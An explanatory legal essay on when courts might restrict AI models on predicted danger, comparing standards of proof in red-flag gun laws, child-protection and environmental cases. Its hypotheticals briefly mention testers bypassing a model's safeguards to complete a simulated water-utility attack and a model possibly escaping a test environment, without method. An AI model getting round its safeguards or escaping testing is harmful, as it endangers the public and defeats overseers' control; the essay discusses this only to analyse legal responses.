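# Restricting AI models on predicted danger under a civil standard of proof

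## What does it mean to restrict an AI model on a finding of predicted danger?

An AI model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot, and its developer is the company that builds it. A restriction order is a binding order to suspend, limit or withdraw a model, or to stop its development. Courts and regulators mostly act against companies that have broken a law or are hurting someone, but they can also act on a predicted-danger finding. This is a judge's or official's conclusion that a model is likely enough to cause serious harm in the future to justify restricting it now. American courts already make such findings about people, for instance when they issue an extreme risk protection order (ERPO), a civil order under a "red-flag" law that temporarily bars a person judged dangerous from having guns.

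Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Outside testers report that, after they bypassed its safeguards, the model carried out most of an attack on a simulated water utility. No statute forbids the release, and the model has hurt nobody. The developer answers that success in a simulation doesn't show the model could attack a real utility, and that it has since repaired the safeguards. A state attorney general asks a judge to stop the release anyway. The judge has to rule before anyone can know who is right, and either ruling has consequences. In *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, the legal news service Law360 asked whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens, and traced the question to the industry's own executives, who increasingly assert that their technology could threaten humanity's existence.

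### Past violation, present harm, predicted harm

A judge might stop a model because its developer has already broken the law, because the model is harming people now, or because it may harm them later. The third reason is a finding of predicted danger, which a judge can make even if the developer has broken no law and the model has harmed no one. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, relies instead on past and continuing conduct. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists requests to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent.

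Under English child-protection law, a court may consider taking a child into care if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm". The UK Supreme Court's *Re S-B (Children)* (2009) concerned two brothers. Doctors had found bruises on the elder when he was four weeks old. Social workers removed the younger from his mother shortly after his birth. Nobody had ever harmed him, so the case for keeping him away from her rested entirely on predicted harm.

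American environmental statutes make a similar distinction. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a federal appeals court compared two parts of the Clean Air Act. One required regulators to find an actual adverse effect on health before listing a pollutant, while the other let them control a fuel additive, in that case lead, if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The judges reasoned that endangering is less than harming, since a hurricane can endanger a town and leave it untouched. So nobody can refute a finding of predicted danger merely by pointing out that the harm never came. This is awkward for a developer, because if a judge suspends its model and nothing happens, that outcome doesn't show whether the suspension worked or was needless.

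### Who has to prove what, and when

A standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that a fact is true. The U.S. Supreme Court described three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which a mother had asked a court to commit her son indefinitely to a mental hospital. The ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, requires showing that a fact is more likely true than not. The two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. Clear and convincing evidence requires showing that the fact is highly probable. American courts use this standard in some fraud cases and in deportation, and *Addington* made it the constitutional minimum for indefinite commitment. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is used mainly in criminal trials, where society bears almost the entire risk of error.

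Frank Addington disputed the forecast that he was probably dangerous, though he conceded that he was mentally ill and did not contest the assaults and threats in his past. The justices declined to require the criminal standard of proof, partly because psychiatric judgement is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet it. AI models are a new kind of software, and forecasts about them seem no easier to prove. The justices also acknowledged that the names of the standards may matter less than lawyers suppose, since no study had directly tested how jurors understand them.

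The burden of proof is the duty to persuade. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with that burden loses. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward, and it can fall on the other side. In the water-utility case, the developer holds most of the test logs. A legislature could require the developer to produce them while still requiring the attorney general to persuade the judge.

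Legislatures can also shift the burden of proof, though American judges expect them to say so. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had in effect required industry to prove that some level of exposure to benzene was safe. A plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that whoever proposes a rule or order ordinarily carries the burden, and that Congress had shifted it for some toxic substances but not in the workplace-safety statute.

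Timing also changes the inquiry. At a full hearing, both sides present evidence. A judge issues an ex parte order earlier, before hearing from the respondent, the person or company against whom someone seeks the order. Ex parte orders are short for that reason, typically lasting two to 21 days in red-flag cases, according to *Extreme Risk Protection Order or "Red Flag" Laws* (Otis, 2024). A temporary order preserves the existing situation while a case is in progress. A final order follows the decision on the merits but is not necessarily permanent. In many states, a final extreme risk protection order (ERPO) lasts a year. An injunction, the usual name for a court order to do or stop doing something, can be temporary or permanent.

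A temporary order also requires a narrower forecast. When environmentalists wanted the pesticide DDT suspended, the D.C. Circuit (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that the official in charge had to consider what harm was likely during the proceedings and weigh its size and likelihood. For the water-utility model, that period is the weeks or months before a full hearing. A danger that would take five years to develop is a weak reason for an emergency order unless something irreversible will happen before the hearing.

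### How sure, and sure of what

The standard of proof determines only how sure the judge must be, and what the judge must be sure of can matter far more.

Take two rules for the water-utility case. Under one, the attorney general must show that the model more likely than not carries at least a 10% risk of disaster within a year. Under the other, she must show that the disaster will more likely than not happen within the year. Both rules use the preponderance standard. Now suppose that the judge, having heard everyone, thinks there is a 60% chance that the testers are right, in which case the risk is 10%, and a 40% chance that the developer is right, in which case there is no risk at all. The attorney general wins under the risk rule, because 60% is more than half. But the judge's overall estimate that the disaster will happen is only

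0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

Under the disaster rule she loses badly. A stricter standard of proof would not close the gap, because even if the judge were 95% sure of the 10% risk, the chance of disaster would still be 9.5%. It can therefore be easier for a state to prove a modest risk beyond reasonable doubt than to prove the disaster itself on a preponderance of the evidence.

The two findings would also need different kinds of evidence. Test results, a history of broken safeguards and signs that attackers want such a tool could all support a finding of a 10% chance of disaster, though the number would still be a judgement. To show that the disaster will probably happen, the attorney general would need evidence that almost nobody has before the event, something close to a known attacker with a workable plan and a reason to think nobody will stop him.

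California law combines strict proof with a modest risk threshold in its statute on "sexually violent predators". The state can hold certain offenders in a hospital after their prison terms if a unanimous jury finds beyond reasonable doubt that they meet the definition, which includes being "likely" to offend again. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002) that, for the experts who screen these cases, "likely" means a "serious and well-founded risk", which is well above a mere possibility but need not exceed 50%. In *P. v. Roberge* (2003), the court applied the same meaning to the jury's verdict. One prosecution expert had used a scoring tool that put Joseph Roberge's chance of another violent sexual offence at 32.7% within five years and 48.6% within ten. The defence's expert put the chance above 50%, so the facts hardly tested the rule. Because the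 tool's estimate for the same man varied with the period, a risk threshold means very little unless it specifies one.

The benzene plurality's test also placed one probability inside another, since OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure presented a significant *risk*. The plurality considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. An industry witness had estimated that benzene would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or one in 15,000 over that period. The plurality did not decide whether that risk was significant, and ruled against OSHA because the agency had never made the required finding.

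The *Ethyl* judges thought the threshold should fall as the feared harm grows. They treated danger as the product of probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can qualify. English judges reason similarly. They ask for a "real possibility" of harm that nobody can sensibly ignore given its gravity, and they accept a smaller chance when the fear is that a child will be killed than when it is that the child will miss school.

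Simple decision theory gives the idea a formula. Let *C* be the cost of restricting a model that would have done no harm, *H* the cost of leaving alone one that causes the disaster, and *p* the probability of disaster. Assume, generously, that the order would prevent the harm. Restricting is then the better bet when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the disaster would be nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If the feared harm is the end of humanity, the threshold approaches zero, and an official could restrict almost any model on almost any evidence.

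I take that to be the strongest reason for distrusting a pure sliding scale.

The benzene plurality raised a similar objection, that OSHA's theory would have let the agency regulate thousands of suspected carcinogens at enormous cost, however minute the risk from each. Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, applied the point to detained offenders by asking whether a 1% chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. A demanding standard of proof offers no real protection if a 1% chance counts as dangerous. Vars argued that the Constitution requires courts to consider the standard of proof and the definition of dangerousness together. He calculated a minimum likelihood of reoffending, using assumptions that favoured the government, and found that only one of the twenty jurisdictions that commit sex offenders required anything close to it.

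English judges require only a real possibility of future harm, but as a safeguard they require the party seeking the order to prove the past events behind the prediction on the balance of probabilities, the English name for preponderance. In William's case, the trial judge reasoned that the mother might have injured Jason and so might injure William, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. The court returned to the point in *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), where Lady Hale criticised an earlier judge for confusing the degree of likelihood the law requires with the facts needed to establish it. If suspicion were enough, accused parents would have to prove that the abuse never happened.

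If the English rule applied to AI, the attorney general could not argue that the model might escape from a test environment because it might have done so before; she would have to prove the earlier escape. The rule would put less constraint on the next step, which is to predict from a proven test result how the model will behave outside testing. With a new model, the case may depend mostly on that prediction.

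### What an order can restrict

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps control of the weights and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and an order against the developer does not erase the copies other people already have.

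A court order could restrict a model in several ways. It could halt training, in which case the forecast concerns a model that does not fully exist yet, and testers can examine only unfinished versions. It could bar the developer from using an unreleased model internally, or bar only public release and let internal use continue. It could require the developer to block one capability, such as help with computer intrusion, while leaving the model available for other uses. Or it could cut off one user's access, which comes closest to a red-flag order because the danger then lies largely in the person.

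The choice among these restrictions can depend on how strong the forecast is. The *Ethyl* judges drew on an earlier case in which a mining company was discharging asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. The theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was medically respectable but unproven. The court in that case accepted that the discharge endangered health, but because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate halt. A judge with similar doubts about the water-utility model might block its intrusion capability, or delay its release until the testers have tried the repaired safeguards.

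In the United States, plaintiffs sought orders against AI developers in 2026. Besides Florida's suit, nonprofit groups sued companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, claiming that they were knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to a summary CBS News carried with *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. The US government also issued a directive against Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

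## How do red-flag gun laws allocate the burden of proof?

Under a red-flag law, whoever asks a judge to take away someone's guns must prove that the person is dangerous. In most states with such a law, the burden shifts once the judge issues a final order, and an owner who wants his guns back early must prove that he is no longer dangerous. A law for AI models could copy that arrangement or reverse it.

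Twenty-two states and Washington, D.C., have red-flag laws. Some sources give 21 because they predate Maine's law. Ballotpedia's *Maine Extreme Risk Protection Orders Initiative (2025)* counted 21 states as of June 2025. Maine voters approved their law that November, and Maine Morning Star's *Maine's new red flag law takes effect* (2026) reported that it took effect on 21 February 2026.

Maine already had a "yellow flag" law, which these counts leave out. Only police can start that process. They must take the person into protective custody and hold them for a mental health evaluation, according to GBH's *Mainers pass Question 2 enacting red flag gun law* (2025). Most red-flag laws let relatives petition a judge directly, and the judge can find the person dangerous without a diagnosis.

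### One order, from petition to expiry

Suppose a woman in Denver learns that her brother has threatened to shoot his former boss and has just bought a rifle. She can petition a court as a family member under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 23-170* (2023), which re-enacted the state's red-flag statute. Police can petition too, as can doctors, therapists and teachers who have dealt with him or his child in the past six months. The General Assembly's *Expand List of Petitioners for Protection Order* (2026) has also allowed hospitals, school districts and colleges to petition since April 2026.

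She has to sign an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, setting out the "specific statements, actions, or facts" that make her reasonably fear future dangerous acts by her brother. She must also list the guns she thinks he has and disclose any lawsuit between them, which may help a judge spot a petition that grew out of a family quarrel. She pays no filing fee. At this point she carries both the burden of production and the burden of proof, and her brother doesn't know about the case.

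A judge hears her on the same day or the next court day. To get a temporary order, she must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her brother poses a "significant risk" of injuring himself or others "in the near future" if he has a gun. If she does, the judge must issue the order. It lasts until the full hearing, which the court must schedule within 14 days.

Even a preponderance standard is easier to meet than it sounds when a woman seeks an emergency order against her brother, and many states require less. Her brother is absent, so the judge hears only her evidence. If she is believable and her account is alarming enough, she will probably win, even if he has a good answer to it.

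A gun owner first hears of the case when an officer serves him with the temporary order, the petition and the notice of the hearing, and asks him to hand over all his guns immediately. Within 48 hours he can file proof that he has handed them over, or swear that he had none. If he does neither within two court days, the court clerk alerts the police, who must try to find out whether he has kept any. To get a search warrant, a relative or an officer must then swear to facts showing probable cause to believe he still has guns. Probable cause is a lower standard, but whether he has guns is a simpler question than whether he is dangerous. Knowingly keeping a gun in breach of the order is a misdemeanour, which a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

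At the full hearing, the standard of proof rises to clear and convincing evidence. The brother now has a lawyer appointed and paid by the court, and he can call witnesses and cross-examine his sister's. He doesn't have to prove he is harmless. If the evidence leans only slightly towards his sister, she loses and the temporary order ends. But if he fails to appear, the judge may issue the order in his absence.

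If the petitioner wins, the final order lasts 364 days. The standards for both orders are unchanged in May 2026 copies of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

The final order requires stricter proof than the temporary order, but a change in what the judge must predict partly offsets this. A temporary order requires that the feared injury be "in the near future". A final order drops that requirement, and the judge need only find a significant risk. The statute doesn't define "significant risk" or attach a probability to it, so two judges who agree on the odds of a shooting could still reach opposite results.

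In Colorado, the sister, another relative or the police can ask to renew the order during its last 63 days. Whoever asks bears the burden of proof again and must show a significant risk by clear and convincing evidence. If the brother doesn't contest the renewal, a sworn statement that nothing important has changed can be enough. Each renewal can last up to a year.

### When the respondent has to prove he is safe

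Colorado lets the brother ask once for the order to end early. He then bears the burden of proof, under the same high standard his sister had to meet. The court must end the order if he proves by clear and convincing evidence that he no longer poses a significant risk.

This matters most when the evidence is mixed. American law attaches no official percentage to "clear and convincing", but suppose it means 75%, and let *r* be the judge's probability that the brother poses a significant risk. The sister can get a final order only if

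*r* ≥ 0.75,

whereas the brother can end one only if 1 − *r* ≥ 0.75, or

*r* ≤ 0.25.

Suppose that after six months he has finished a treatment programme and stopped talking about his old boss, and the judge now puts *r* at 0.5. His sister could not get a new order on that evidence, but he can't end the existing one either, so he stays without guns until day 364. If she seeks a renewal and he contests it, she loses, because she has the burden of proof again. In Colorado, the expiry date therefore protects him more than his right to ask for the order to end early. The judge can postpone a decision on his request if there is a strong possibility of ending the order later, which makes the rule slightly less strict.

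There are decent reasons to shift the burden at this stage. A judge has already found the respondent dangerous after hearing both sides, and he has most of the evidence about what has changed, such as treatment records and the testimony of people who see him every day. A petitioner who is frightened of him also shouldn't have to prove her case again every time he asks to end the order. But it is hard for him to prove that he won't be dangerous in the future, and it may be especially hard for a man who was never dangerous, since he has no recovery to show.

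States differ on who bears the burden of proof when a respondent asks to end an order. Giffords (2025), a gun-safety group that compared the laws of 21 states and Washington, D.C., lists a dozen states where the respondent bears it. Seven of them, including Florida and New York, require clear and convincing evidence. In Illinois, the petitioner needs clear and convincing evidence to obtain a final order, but the respondent needs only a preponderance to end it. In Vermont, the order ends unless the state proves that the respondent is still dangerous.

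Indiana changes who bears the burden of proof as time passes. Police there can seize guns before any court order, after which the state must prove dangerousness by clear and convincing evidence. The owner can ask for the guns back after 180 days. During the first year he must show by a preponderance that he is no longer dangerous, but after that the state must prove that he still is. Of the schemes Giffords describes, this one seems to account best for evidence of dangerousness becoming less predictive with age, because the state must eventually prove dangerousness again.

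### What judges weigh

Colorado judges can consider any relevant evidence, and the statute lists examples. Some are direct signs of violence, including a recent violent act or credible threat, a pattern of such acts or threats over the past year, a history of using physical force, and stalking. Others come from earlier cases, such as violations of protection orders, a conviction involving domestic violence, or an arrest for certain crimes. Judges can also consider drug or alcohol abuse, reckless use of a gun, and a recent purchase of guns or ammunition.

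Nearly all of this evidence is past conduct, which the judge must use to predict future danger. The statute assigns no weights to these factors, and several are weak evidence on their own. Buying ammunition is ordinarily legal, and an arrest may have been a mistake. The brother's new rifle would mean little without the threat. Judges can also consider whether he has to carry a gun at work, which has more to do with how much the order would burden him than with how dangerous he is.

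In Connecticut, judges must consider recent threats or acts of violence and recent cruelty to animals, and may also consider matters such as reckless display of a gun, according to WomensLaw's *How will a judge decide whether to issue a risk protection order?*

Judges can grant most petitions even under a strict standard of proof. Minnesota requires clear and convincing evidence for a final order, yet judges there granted 96% of requests, according to state court data reported in CBS News' *Minnesota Legislature considers changes to "red flag" gun law* (2026). Petitions rose from 138 in 2024 to 314 in 2025. Police file most of them, and the grant rate may be high because police bring only strong cases or because judges defer to them. The rate doesn't measure how often the predictions of danger were right.

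Petitioners sometimes fail. In a 2012 Connecticut case published by FindLaw, the two sides agreed to postpone the hearing for 90 days so that the gun owner could get medical treatment, then postponed it twice more. In May, the judge found that the state had not met its burden of proving a risk of imminent injury by clear and convincing evidence, and ordered the return of the guns, which the owner had been without for months.

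### How the states differ

Fifteen of the 21 states in the Giffords comparison require clear and convincing evidence for a final order. Massachusetts, Washington and four others require only a preponderance of the evidence, as does the District of Columbia. The table follows Giffords except in Colorado's row, which follows the state's statute. The comparison dates from March 2025, so it omits Maine.

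| State | To get a temporary order without notice | To get a final order | Length of final order | To end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Preponderance: significant risk in the near future | Clear and convincing: significant risk | 364 days | Respondent must prove he is safe, clear and convincing |
| California | Substantial likelihood of significant danger in the near future | Clear and convincing: significant danger | One to five years | Order ends if clear and convincing evidence of danger no longer exists |
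| Connecticut | Probable cause: risk of imminent injury | Clear and convincing: risk of imminent injury | No end date | State must prove continuing risk, clear and convincing |
| Florida | Reasonable cause: significant danger in the near future | Clear and convincing: significant danger | Up to one year | Respondent must prove he is safe, clear and convincing |
| Maryland | Reasonable grounds: immediate and present danger | Clear and convincing: danger of causing injury | Up to one year | Hearing, with no burden listed |
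| Massachusetts | Reasonable cause: risk of bodily injury | Preponderance: risk of bodily injury | Up to one year | Hearing, with no burden listed |
| New York | Probable cause: likely to cause serious harm | Clear and convincing: likely to cause serious harm | Up to one year | Respondent must prove changed circumstances, clear and convincing |
| Washington | Reasonable cause: significant danger in the near future | Preponderance: significant danger | Up to one year | Respondent must prove he is safe, preponderance |

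The laws' wording on risk varies as much as their standards of proof. Connecticut's statute, reproduced in WomensLaw's *Seizure of firearms of person posing risk of imminent personal injury*, requires a "risk of imminent personal injury", which limits how far off the injury can be but does not specify how large the risk must be. For a final order, Colorado requires a significant risk but does not specify how soon the injury must be expected. Massachusetts specifies neither size nor timing and uses the lower standard of proof, so on paper its final order is among the easiest to get. New York's "likely" may not mean more than 50%, since California's highest court read the same word in that state's sex-offender statute as something less.

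Connecticut's order has no end date. According to WomensLaw's *Firearms seizure law*, it continues until the respondent successfully asks a court to end it. He must wait at least 180 days after the hearing before asking, and the state then has to prove its case again. Florida's order has a fixed limit, but a respondent who wants it ended early bears the burden of proof. Which state's rule is better for a respondent depends on how quickly he can show improvement and whether he is organised enough to go back to court.

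The length of an order may matter more than the standard of proof. California can disarm someone for up to five years, and in early 2026 Minnesota legislators were considering five-year orders for some cases. Forecasting five years ahead is much harder than forecasting two weeks ahead, but neither state requires stronger proof for a longer final order. California lets respondents ask once a year to have the order ended early.

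Oregon requires clear and convincing evidence even for an ex parte order, which is unusually strict. The order then stays in force for up to a year unless the respondent requests a hearing within 30 days, whereas Colorado schedules a hearing automatically. Michigan requires clear and convincing evidence for a temporary order but only a preponderance for a final one. The stricter standard applies to whether the delay needed to give notice would cause immediate and irreparable harm, so the petitioner must meet it to get an order before the respondent is heard.

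### The comparison with domestic-violence orders

Legislators modelled red-flag orders on domestic-violence restraining orders, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Red Flag Laws*. Supporters of a preponderance standard can point to that history. A domestic-violence order can keep a man out of his own home, so it isn't obvious that taking his guns for a year should require stronger proof.

Washington uses a preponderance standard for both domestic-violence and red-flag orders. However, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.105.225* requires the person seeking a domestic-violence order to prove that she "has been subjected to domestic violence by the respondent". This is a past event that she can describe, and photographs or messages may support her. The legislature has in effect already decided that past violence, once proved, justifies protection. In a red-flag case, the judge must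 also predict what the respondent will do.

The preponderance standard gives a red-flag respondent less protection than someone accused of past violence, who can defend himself by showing that it probably didn't happen. The respondent may have to concede everything in the petition and argue about whether it shows that he is dangerous. Because he need only pose a "significant danger", a judge can find against him while thinking that he will probably never hurt anyone. This seems to me the best argument for requiring more than a preponderance in red-flag cases, though a clearer definition of the danger would address much of the problem.

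In Washington, according to WomensLaw, a judge should not refuse a red-flag order only because time has passed since the incident that prompted the petition. The rule makes sense for a victim who was too frightened to act quickly. But when a judge is predicting future danger, it could lead them to treat old evidence as if it were new, unless they still take the delay into account.

Some states require proof of past conduct as well as a prediction of harm. In Michigan, the petitioner must show that the respondent can reasonably be expected to cause serious injury in the near future and that he has done or threatened something that supports this expectation. Nevada requires proof of an imminent risk, high-risk behaviour and the failure of less restrictive measures. These requirements, like the English rule in child-protection cases, give the respondent specific facts to dispute.

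### Kopel's objections

David Kopel, a firearms-law scholar at the Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank, has argued that a fair red-flag law would provide respondents with lawyers, let them cross-examine their accusers and give victims of false petitions a remedy. Colorado's current statute largely but not fully meets these conditions.

At the full hearing, the judge must let both sides cross-examine witnesses but may also accept sworn affidavits in place of live testimony. The statute doesn't specify what happens if the brother wants to question someone who has sent only an affidavit. He can't question anyone at the temporary stage, because he isn't there. If his sister gave evidence by telephone at that stage, the court must give him a record of it before the full hearing, so he can at least compare her two accounts.

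In Colorado, the court appoints a lawyer for the respondent as soon as someone files a petition, and pays the fees. The notice on a temporary order tells him about this. The notice on a final order, which explains his right to ask the court to end the order early, says only that he may seek a lawyer's advice. If he has to pay for that lawyer himself, he loses court-funded help at the stage where he carries the burden of proof.

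The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 also sets conditions for states that spend certain federal justice grants on red-flag programmes. These states must give respondents notice, an in-person hearing, access to the opposing evidence and the right to confront adverse witnesses. The programmes must include penalties for abuse, and judges may not rely on unsworn or speculative evidence. Any forecast involves some speculation, so this last condition presumably means that the facts behind the forecast must be solid. Respondents must also have the right to a lawyer, but "at no expense to the government", so a state can comply by letting them hire their own. Kopel's complaint about lawyers therefore still applies in states that have not followed Colorado. States that don't use the grants for red-flag programmes need not meet any of these conditions.

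Someone who files a malicious or knowingly false red-flag petition in Colorado may face prosecution or civil liability. To win a lawsuit, though, the respondent would need evidence of what the petitioner knew or intended, and the red-flag statute sets no damages. The statute also protects people who act in good faith, so a sister who honestly misunderstood her brother would owe him nothing, even if her mistake left him without his guns for two weeks.

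## How accurate are red-flag findings, and what proof does the Constitution require?

Researchers can count how often judges grant red-flag petitions, and they have estimated how many suicides the orders prevent. Neither number measures how often judges are right about who is dangerous, and that accuracy may be impossible to measure. The Constitution doesn't set a minimum accuracy rate. It requires stronger proof when the respondent has more to lose, and a company's interest in selling a product counts for less than a person's interest in avoiding commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

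### What petitioners allege and how often they win

*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the court files of 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Maryland and Washington. Police filed about 90% of them. Relatives could not file in Connecticut or Florida at the time, but in Colorado and Maryland people other than police filed around 45% of petitions.

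Half the petitions described a threat of violence against someone else, and 44% described suicidal threats, thoughts or attempts. About a quarter described both. In 84% of cases the respondent had a gun or recent access to one, and 36% of petitions mentioned unlawful or reckless use of a gun. But only 38% of the violent threats involved a gun, so judges often had to infer from other evidence that the respondent might use one.

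Judges granted most requests for red-flag orders. In the three states whose files included refused emergency petitions, they granted 89% of requests for ex parte orders. At final hearings they granted 77.5% of requests, counting orders to which the respondent agreed. The rate at final hearings ranged from 51% in Connecticut to 94% in Florida. Connecticut's figure is misleadingly low because another 28% of its cases ended another way, such as with the respondent transferring his guns to someone else.

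The standard of proof doesn't seem to explain these differences. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for a final order and Washington requires only a preponderance, yet Washington's judges granted a smaller share, 88%. The Washington files also left out cases in which a judge had refused the emergency order, which should have removed some of the weakest petitions and raised that share.

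### How many orders prevent one suicide?

Suicide is easier to study than most of the harms that judges try to predict, because death certificates record it. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) matched 4,583 respondents to death records and found that 45 had died by suicide, 20 of them with a gun. The researchers had no comparison group of similar people without orders, so they worked backwards from the deaths.

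They first estimated how many suicide attempts those deaths represented. About 90% of attempts with a gun are fatal, so 20 gun deaths imply about 22 attempts. The fatality rate is about 2% for drug overdoses and 1% for cutting, so one death implies 50 attempts by overdose or 100 by cutting. By this method, the 25 deaths without a gun implied 794 attempts.

Then they assumed that the same attempts would have happened without the orders, but that people would have used a gun in 39% of those 794. The expected number of deaths is then roughly

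20 + (0.39 × 794 × 0.90) + (0.61 × 25) ≈ 314.

Only 45 people died, so the orders would have prevented about 269 suicides, or one for every 17 orders. Among the 2,850 respondents whose petitions mentioned a suicide concern, the estimate was one for every 13 orders.

The 39% comes from a statistical comparison of gun ownership across states. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used records of California handgun owners who had died by suicide, and estimated that men who own handguns use a gun in 28% of attempts. It applied this figure to an earlier group of 762 Connecticut respondents and estimated that one suicide was prevented for every 22 orders. Swanson's team had estimated one for every ten in that group, but assumed that respondents would have used a gun in 70% of attempts. With the 28% figure, the four-state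 estimate becomes one for every 23 or 24.

These estimates also depend on very few deaths. In the Connecticut group, 21 people died by suicide, which implied 187 attempts. One death by cutting accounted for 77 of those attempts, and two overdoses accounted for another 80. If the person who died by cutting had survived, the same calculation would have given one suicide prevented for about every 61 orders instead of every 22. Swanson and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals for their figures.

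They may also have underestimated the benefit, because their method does not count it as a benefit when someone gets treatment after an order and never attempts suicide. Some separate evidence suggests that the orders work. Guns accounted for 44% of the suicides among respondents, against about 70% among men in the five states with the highest gun ownership. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that had passed red-flag laws with counties in eight that had not. It associated the laws with 675 fewer gun suicides and found no measurable rise in suicides by other methods. An earlier study of San Diego County found no significant effect, but judges there had issued only 355 orders over four years, in a population of 2.6 million.

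The orders probably prevent suicides, though nobody knows precisely how many. Even on Swanson's figures, only about 7% of respondents would have died by suicide without an order, over an average of two years. The other 93% of orders weren't necessarily wrongful, because many respondents had threatened other people and a judge could reasonably call a 7% chance of death a significant risk.

### Why a wrongful order is hard to detect

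Suppose the Denver man whose sister petitioned against him gives up his rifle, and a year passes without violence. Nobody can tell whether the order prevented a shooting or was unnecessary, because taking away the rifle made the forecast impossible to test. Suspending a model creates the same problem.

Wrongly refusing an order is much easier to see than granting a needless one. If the judge refuses and the respondent then shoots someone, the shooting will expose the mistake. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to grant more orders over time, even if many of them are needless.

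Arrest records don't solve the problem. Reduce the Risk's *Study Shows ‘Red Flag’ Laws Lead to Less Arrests* (2026) describes research in which respondents were significantly less likely to be arrested while their orders were in force than in the six months before. But people usually become respondents during the worst weeks of a crisis, and some would have calmed down without an order. A better test would compare similar people who came before strict and lenient judges. Miller and colleagues knew of no study directly comparing respondents' suicide rate with that of similar people without orders.

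Appeals can catch a different kind of error, an order that lacks evidence. Bearing Arms' *When Grief Leads to Disarmament* (2026), from a gun-rights site, describes a New Jersey couple known in court as E.S. and L.M.P. After E.S. made alarming comments and went to hospital for a mental health evaluation, L.M.P. voluntarily handed over a gun. Police still obtained a final order against her. She argued on appeal that she had never expressed a wish to harm anyone, and the court reversed the order for lack of evidence. According to Boise Gun Club's *Red Flag Order Reversed*, the police had come to tell the couple that their son had died, and the reversal came in January 2026, some 16 months after the final hearing. The ruling established only that the police had not proved their case, since no court could establish that she would have been safe with the gun.

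Some judges catch thin evidence earlier. In 2026, a judge refused a school district's request for an order against a 13-year-old in Saratoga County, New York, who had said "I can't wait to shoot up the school". The district had inferred that the boy had access to guns because his father ran a firearms business from home, according to excerpts from the decision in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Judge Rejects School's Request for "Red Flag" Order Against 13-Year-Old* (2026). The judge found no evidence that the boy could get at the guns, which state and federal rules required his father to store securely.

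### A base-rate example

A test can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1% of a population of 10,000 are dangerous, meaning that they will seriously hurt someone within a year if they have a gun. A test catches 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 dangerous people, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the share of flagged people who are dangerous is

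80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

If a judge had no other evidence, a positive result would not meet even the preponderance standard.

But red-flag courts see people whom a relative or a police officer has singled out, usually because of something alarming, rather than whole populations. Suppose, again inventing the number, that 20% of the people named in petitions are dangerous. Among 10,000 of them, the same test would flag 1,600 dangerous people and 400 harmless ones, so 80% of those flagged would be dangerous. If more than about 6% of the people named are dangerous, a positive result makes danger more likely than not. At about 16%, the probability reaches the 75% used earlier to stand for clear and convincing evidence.

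This works only if the test adds new information. If the sister petitioned because her brother threatened his boss, the 20% starting estimate already takes the threat into account, and the judge shouldn't count it again. A written plan that the police found later would be new evidence.

Knowing the respondent also doesn't guarantee a good petition. Barnard, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Colorado’s first year of extreme risk protection orders*, found that judges granted 85% of police petitions but only 15% of those from family members. They identified four obvious misuses of the law, none of which succeeded. Relatives may have named less dangerous people or had less help presenting their evidence. Either way, assuming the same base rate for everyone who reaches court would be a mistake.

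The starting rate can also change over time. New York issued 538 orders in 2021 and 4,257 in 2022, according to The Post-Journal's *New York Appeals Court Upholds ‘Red Flag’ Law* (2024). The number of dangerous gun owners is very unlikely to have risen eightfold in a year, so petitioners were probably bringing cases that they would previously have handled differently or ignored. Some of those people may have been dangerous, but bringing more cases usually means including weaker ones. Nobody has even a rough starting rate for a new AI model.

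### What the Constitution requires

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its main test for how much procedure the government owes someone in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The justices weighed his interest in the payments against the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. They also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce mistakes and how far extra safeguards would reduce them. They ruled against him, partly because such decisions relied mostly on medical records and he could recover the money if he won later.

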